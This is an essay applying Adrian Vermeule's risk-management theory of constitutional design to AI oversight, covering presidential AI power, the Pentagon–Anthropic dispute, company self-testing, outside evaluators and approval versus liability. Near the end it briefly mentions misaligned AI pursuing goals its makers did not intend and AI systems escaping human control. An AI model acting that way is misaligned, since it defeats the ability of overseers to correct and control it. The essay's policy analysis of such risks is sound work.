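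Vermeule is right that fat tails alone favour neither side, but one tail may still be fatter than the other. Suppose that a dictatorship would do 1,000 units of harm, and that a safeguard reduces the chance of one from 2% to 0.5%, including the chance that the safeguard itself causes one. The safeguard then prevents 15 units of expected harm and is worth having if its other drawbacks amount to less than that. Maximin ignores the difference between 2% and 0.5%, but Vermeule's own rule takes account of it, as would a precautionary rule of making disaster as unlikely as possible. If the two percentages were reversed, both of these rules would count against the safeguard.

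Nobody knows the real percentages, but it may be possible to rank the two dangers without them. A president who commands an unrestrained army could seize power directly. Gridlock would produce a dictator only if a crisis occurred, the public blamed the constitution for it, and a willing leader found enough support. A process with more steps usually has more chances to stop, although a severe crisis might bring about the other steps together. Vermeule calls the gridlock scenario remote and does not compare it with the danger that the separation of powers guards against. The scenario is enough to answer someone who thinks safeguards carry no risk of disaster, but not someone who has considered both risks and thinks one is larger.

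### Biased officials

The result of such a comparison depends on who makes it. Officials may be too optimistic, neglect harms that are hard to measure, or give in to pressure from companies. Some defenders of precaution accept that weighing all the risks is best in principle, but think officials would do it so badly that a fixed rule would be safer.

Vermeule answers in *Optimizing Constitutionalism* that biases can also lead to either too much precaution or too little. An optimistic regulator may underestimate the danger of a chemical but may also overestimate how well a ban would work. Different biases can have opposite effects. Regulators may neglect harms they cannot measure, but people also tend to give a vivid story more weight than dull statistics. Some judges support strict protection for speech because they expect later judges to panic in a crisis. Vermeule thinks these judges may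 themselves be panicking about a lurid past abuse, and may refuse exceptions that society needs.

As with fat tails, biases on both sides need not cancel out. Some are easy to predict, since officials deciding how much power their own office needs have a personal interest in one answer. For a similar reason, judges must step aside from cases in which they have a financial stake, without first weighing the chance that the money will sway them.

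Vermeule concedes much of this. He says a balanced look at officials' biases might show that those in some field should follow a precautionary rule, and that the answer depends entirely on which biases they have. He insists only that whoever chooses the rule should consider biases in both directions. This is reasonable, but it brings him much closer to the people he criticizes. The people who choose the rule will also have biases, whether they meet soon after a dictatorship or under the control of a popular president.

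### Weights and values

In *A Fox in the Hedges*, a review of Vermeule's book, the law professor Jonathan Turley (2015) objected that Vermeule never properly defines risk. Vermeule says he generally uses the word in its everyday sense, which covers known probabilities, uncertainty and ignorance. That broad sense is good enough for a checklist, because a designer can list a danger without knowing how likely it is. It is a bigger problem for a formula that subtracts one risk from another.

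Turley also complained that Vermeule gives no method for weighting risks, so the answer depends on who does the weighing. His main example was recess appointments. Vermeule gave little weight to the risk that they would expand presidential power, because they are temporary, but he took the risks of empty posts and a public backlash seriously. Turley replied that acting officials usually fill empty posts and that the backlash was far-fetched. He thought Vermeule had considered the appointments in isolation, even though presidents were already claiming sweeping powers over surveillance and targeted killing. Someone using Vermeule's method with Turley's weights could arrive at a much stricter rule.

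Vermeule has no good answer to this. His rule may still filter out one-sided arguments, but his claim that the appeals court managed the risks badly relies on his own weights, which he does little to defend.

Turley suggests that the growth of executive power may threaten the whole constitutional system. If so, he argues, Vermeule's approach manages risk poorly even on its own terms. The optimizing rule can account for this threat by giving a very large harm a very large weight, though Turley would still have to show that a particular power makes collapse noticeably more likely. But his point about judging powers in isolation exposes a weakness in granting them one at a time. Ten new powers might each seem worth granting, yet together let a president escape control. To guard against that, a designer would have to compare whole packages of powers, which is much harder than judging each change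 separately.

Turley's last objection is that constitutional values are more than risks. He thinks a designer who replaces the value of free speech with the risk of losing it leaves something out. He says the same of the constitution's structure, which he thinks expresses the ideal of self-government and shapes how people behave. For instance, an empty post gives the president a reason to bargain with the Senate.

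Vermeule can accommodate part of this. A designer could count the bargaining as a benefit of the Senate's role, and Vermeule's rule already allows a violation of rights to count as a harm in itself. But the rule cannot accommodate a right that officials must respect even when violating it would prevent more violations elsewhere.

Vermeule comes closest to answering that view in his reply to the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Waldron values the separation of powers for its own sake, because he thinks the legislature, the executive and the courts should each have a separate say before the state uses its power against anyone. Vermeule calls this circular, since it seems to mean that powers should be separate because separation is good. He also thinks it is self-defeating, because all three branches have their say when an agency is given its powers: Congress passes the statute, the president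 signs it and the courts can review it. Forbidding the agency to combine functions would then frustrate what they decided.

The charge of self-defeat is weaker than it looks. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1947, the Securities and Exchange Commission rejected a company's reorganization plan under a statute that required such plans to be "fair and equitable", though the Commission had no earlier rule against what the company proposed. Waldron could reply that Congress never had a say in the standard the Commission applied to the company.

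Vermeule's deeper answer is that impartiality and the separation of powers are useful but not sacred, so a government may trade them for other goods. No evidence about risks could settle his disagreement with someone who thinks people are entitled to an impartial judge even when a biased one would do more good overall.

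## What the framework implies for institutions that oversee AI

Vermeule published his book before governments began to regulate advanced AI, and nobody appears to have applied it to the subject since, so any account of its implications for AI oversight is a reconstruction. The basic problem is that a government with strong powers over AI could abuse them, but weaker powers might not be enough to restrain AI companies.

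### Presidents, companies and friction

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) made a largely precautionary case about the first danger. He argued that the main limits on American presidents have been practical. The executive branch has nearly three million employees, and no president can know what most of them are doing. They can delay carrying out an order, misread it or never hear of it. He thinks AI that exists now, or will within a few years, could remove these limits.

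Rozenshtein described five ways this could happen. Attacks that use AI could justify emergency powers that never lapse. Automated surveillance could catch every breach of the law, including minor ones that Congress, when it set harsh penalties, expected officials to ignore. The government could flood public debate with messages tailored to each citizen. Secret military systems could act within seconds, before Congress or a court could object. A model trained on the president's speeches and orders could check every memo in the government against the president's preferences. He concluded that bureaucratic friction may be "what stands between us and tyranny".

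In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a podcast conversation with Rozenshtein about the lecture, Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith asked why such control would be bad if voters chose the president and the AI obeyed the law. He also doubted that the government could build such a system within three to five years. Rozenshtein conceded that total control was unlikely so soon but said that even a 10% more powerful executive would matter. He advised people to imagine the power in the hands of "the other guy". This advice resembles Hume's maxim about knaves, but Rozenshtein also wants the government to use AI for faster and less biased services, so his thinking is not purely precautionary.

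His proposed remedies include time limits on emergencies, an independent inspector general for AI and a rule that Congress must authorize the government's use of powerful systems. He admits that a president could veto such laws, interpret them narrowly or use secrecy rules to hide the systems. He has no full answer to these futility arguments.

Friction also slows good orders. An official who can stall an order to spy on the opposition can also stall an order to inspect an AI company. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully*, which argues for spreading AI oversight beyond the executive, accepts that this could delay good policies. One of its examples, a bill in Congress called the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, handles this problem better. It would let workers sue in federal court if the Labor Department had not ruled on their retaliation complaints within 180 days, so a hostile administration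 could delay a case but could not block it by doing nothing.

The opposite danger is an overseer too weak or too slow to control the companies. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a political economist, warns that one company might gain such an advantage from AI that nobody could regulate or compete with it. The essay calls for constraints before that happens, because afterwards may be too late. Rozenshtein wants limits on presidents for much the same reason. Maximin does not rank one danger above the other if both end in dictatorship, and an agency strong enough to stop such a company would also be useful to an ambitious president.

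### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, involves both public and private power. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Pentagon head Pete Hegseth demanded in February 2026 that the company accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused. Five days later, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a significant supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon then ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

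On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the decision two to one. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems created a national-security risk of the kind the law covers.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with a California federal court's decision about a parallel designation. On November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

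In the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an optimizing designer would consider both the risk of a cabinet secretary punishing a company for refusing to help with surveillance and the risk of a private firm deciding what an elected government's armed forces may do. Someone who fears only the government or only companies will see just one of these. The designer would look for a narrower measure that takes both seriously. The Pentagon could have bought a different model, but its contractors might still have built Claude into its systems. It could have prevented that by excluding Claude from those systems after giving Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. Anthropic argues that Congress required this step and that Hegseth skipped it.

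CCIA, a technology industry association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. If that is right, other companies may try to avoid the label by dropping limits on how the government uses their products.

### Companies that test their own models

Hegseth was on one side of a contract dispute and then decided whether the other side was a security risk. This seems to violate the legal maxim that no one should be judge in their own cause. But Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, calls the maxim a misleading half-truth. Sometimes no impartial judge is available, or one would cost too much, know too little or threaten an institution's independence. For instance, members of Congress set their own pay because the framers thought the states would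 control them if the states paid them. A later amendment reduces the temptation for members to raise their own pay by delaying any change until after the next House election.

AI companies judge their own cause when they test a model and decide whether to release it. *The Enlightened Absolutists* similarly criticizes the "constitution" that Anthropic published in early 2026 to describe how Claude should behave. Anthropic wrote, interprets and enforces the document, and can rewrite it. Under the constitution, Claude should resist illegitimate concentrations of power, even by Anthropic, but Anthropic could train Claude to believe that whatever the company does is legitimate.

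Vermeule would treat a complaint like this as only the start of the argument. A company's staff know the model best and can test it while building it, but they have a financial interest in the result. The government may not be neutral either. The Pentagon wanted Claude without Anthropic's limits, and a testing office under the same president might have treated those limits as a defect.

Vermeule's example of local tennis tournaments suggests a compromise. Players call their own lines in the early rounds because referees are expensive, and referees take over in the final rounds. Players have some reason to be fair while they still need each other's cooperation, but Vermeule says they make more self-serving calls as the match nears its end. Self-testing may likewise be good enough for a small update to a weak model. It is probably least reliable when a company is racing to release its most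 powerful model before a rival does, so outside tests would be most valuable then.

Vermeule also recommends looking for substitute protections, which leave a decision with whoever already makes it but make abuse harder or less harmful. The framers let the president pardon traitors, who might be the president's own accomplices, partly because Congress could still impeach the president. With AI, a company could keep control of its tests while the law protected whistleblowers and gave outsiders access to the results.

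### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluation of an AI system before release is a second opinion. Vermeule (2011), in *Second Opinions and Institutional Design*, treated upper houses of parliament and judicial review as second opinions too. He found that a second opinion can help even if it is no more accurate than the first, provided the two decision-makers tend to make different mistakes. The drawbacks of a second opinion include expense, delay and the chance of a disagreement that nobody can resolve.

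A second opinion can also change how the first judge behaves. Some medical studies suggest that doctors take more care when they know a colleague will review their diagnosis. But Vermeule points out that a doctor might take less care, trusting the colleague to catch errors, or might avoid an unusual diagnosis for fear that the colleague would reject it.

Suppose a company's tests miss a dangerous flaw 20% of the time, and an outside evaluator, which knows the model less well, misses it 40% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it 8% of the time. If the evaluator only reruns the company's tests, it misses everything the company missed, so both miss it 20% of the time. If the company relies on the evaluator and tests so carelessly that it misses the flaw 60% of the time, both miss it 24% of the time even when their errors are independent, which is worse than the 20% with careful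 testing and no evaluator.

Independence is hard to preserve when testing is expensive, because an evaluator may reasonably decide to trust the company's conclusion instead of checking it. A second evaluator may then trust them both. Vermeule describes preventing this by either giving the later judge all the information the earlier one had or hiding the earlier judge's opinion. An evaluator could therefore ask for the company's full test data, or finish its own tests before reading the company's conclusion.

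The designer also needs a rule for disagreements. Inaction is the usual default, as when a bill fails unless both houses pass it, but Vermeule sees no logical need for that. *The Enlightened Absolutists* proposes an outside board of five to seven members that could delay any Anthropic release by 90 days pending an independent review. Employees could also trigger the delay by petition. The 90-day limit reduces the harm from delay, but the company and the reviewers may still disagree on day 91, so the designer has to decide beforehand whether the company may then release the model.

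### Experts with the same blind spots

Adding more evaluators does little good if they all think alike. The book's final case study, *The Risks of Expertise* (Vermeule, 2013), is about groupthink among the experts on whom government agencies rely. In his article on second opinions, Vermeule explains that consulting twelve doctors is little better than consulting one if medical schools taught them all the same error. He also cites a review of laboratory experiments which found that three to six opinions provide most of the accuracy that a larger number could.

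Governments are now setting up expert bodies to study AI. LawAI's *Germany Establishes an AI Security Institute* (2026) reports that Germany decided in June to create one, partly inspired by Britain's. Copying a respected institute saves time, and shared tests make results easier to compare. But if several institutes used the same tests and hired people with the same training, their agreement that a model was safe might be little more informative than one institute's finding. The German institute is too new to show whether this will happen.

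A government could reduce the danger by adding people from other fields, even if they know less about AI. Vermeule gives an extreme example in which three experts are each right 80% of the time. Adding two outsiders who are each right only 30% of the time can make the majority right every time, but only if, on every question, at least as many outsiders are right as experts are wrong. He calls this only a theoretical possibility, and in practice badly informed members could easily make a panel worse. More realistically, a fraud investigator on a panel of AI engineers might think of misuses that the engineers had missed.

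### Approval or liability

A government can require companies to get approval before they release a model, or it can make them pay afterwards for any harm the model causes. The choice resembles the one between Marshall's ban on state taxes and Holmes's case-by-case approach.

Liability does not require officials to predict which models will be dangerous, and it lets companies release harmless ones without delay. It suits harms that are limited and easy to trace, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files.

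Liability after the fact works badly for irreversible disasters, because a court cannot reverse deaths and a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose releasing a model has a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of harm, which is an expected harm of $100 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion, and it might release the model for a profit of $20 billion.

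There may also be no chance to correct a mistake. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) favours proactive regulation because it may be too late to react to misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, similarly argue that regulation often arrives after a system's design has had effects that the law can't easily undo. Their point is also a reason not to rely on approval at release, since a model could do damage while its developer is still testing it or using it internally.

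Requiring approval also creates risks, because an office that can refuse any release can favour the government's friends, delay useful models or demand concessions. A president who controlled it could tell a company like Anthropic that its next model would stay off the market until it accepted "all lawful uses". A regulator inside a government department would answer to the president, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* an independent commission probably would too.

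### Comparing the worst cases

Vermeule's formula would apply to a hypothetical country deciding whether to give a regulator an open-ended veto over new models, give it a fixed period to review them, or rely on liability alone. The target risk is harm from releasing an unsafe model. The countervailing risks include delay and abuse of the regulator's power.

| Safeguard | Reduction in target risk | Increase in countervailing risk | Net benefit | Net benefit if unsafe releases do ten times the harm | Net benefit if both kinds of harm are ten times larger |
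|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended veto | 6 | 5 | 1 | 55 | 10 |
| Time-limited review | 4 | 1 | 3 | 39 | 30 |
| Liability | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

With the original numbers, the review is best. If unsafe releases would do ten times as much harm, the veto is best, because its extra protection far outweighs its drawbacks. If the countervailing harm is also ten times larger, the review is best again.

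More generally, if the harm from unsafe releases is multiplied by *a* and the countervailing harm by *b*, the veto is worth 6*a* − 5*b*, the review 4*a* − *b* and liability *a*. The veto is better than the review only if *a* is more than twice *b*, and liability is better than the review only if *b* is more than three times *a*. This calculation favors liability, since it assumes that liability prevents the same share of the harm from a catastrophe as from a small accident.

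Showing that an unsafe model could cause a catastrophe is therefore not enough to justify a veto. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" to AI and concludes that governments may regulate existential risks without conclusive evidence. That is a good reason to act, but it does not favour a veto over a review. Sunstein, writing about climate change, wanted governments to choose the methods that minimize costs. The harm from a veto could also be catastrophic if a president could use it to help make himself a dictator.

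Nobody has reliable estimates of *a* or *b*, but both could grow as models become more capable. A company that released a more capable model carelessly could do more damage, and if Rozenshtein is right, a president who controlled such models would be harder to resist. If both dangers grow at about the same rate, the review remains the best option in this example however powerful AI becomes. Someone who expects AI systems to escape human control altogether will probably think *a* grows much faster, since presidents would lose their power along with everyone else. Someone who thinks loss of control is unlikely but sees democracy as already fragile may think *b* does.

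A designer can also reduce the veto's risks by adding substitute protections. Keeping the veto away from officials who buy AI for the military would remove one motive for abusing it, and letting a court end an unjustified delay would limit the damage. If such measures cut the veto's countervailing risk from 5 to 2, its net benefit in the original case would be 4, and it would beat the review. The review's advantage depends just as much on its details. If officials could renew the review indefinitely, it would effectively become a veto. If it expired and officials had no power to block a model that had failed its tests, it would prevent much less harm.
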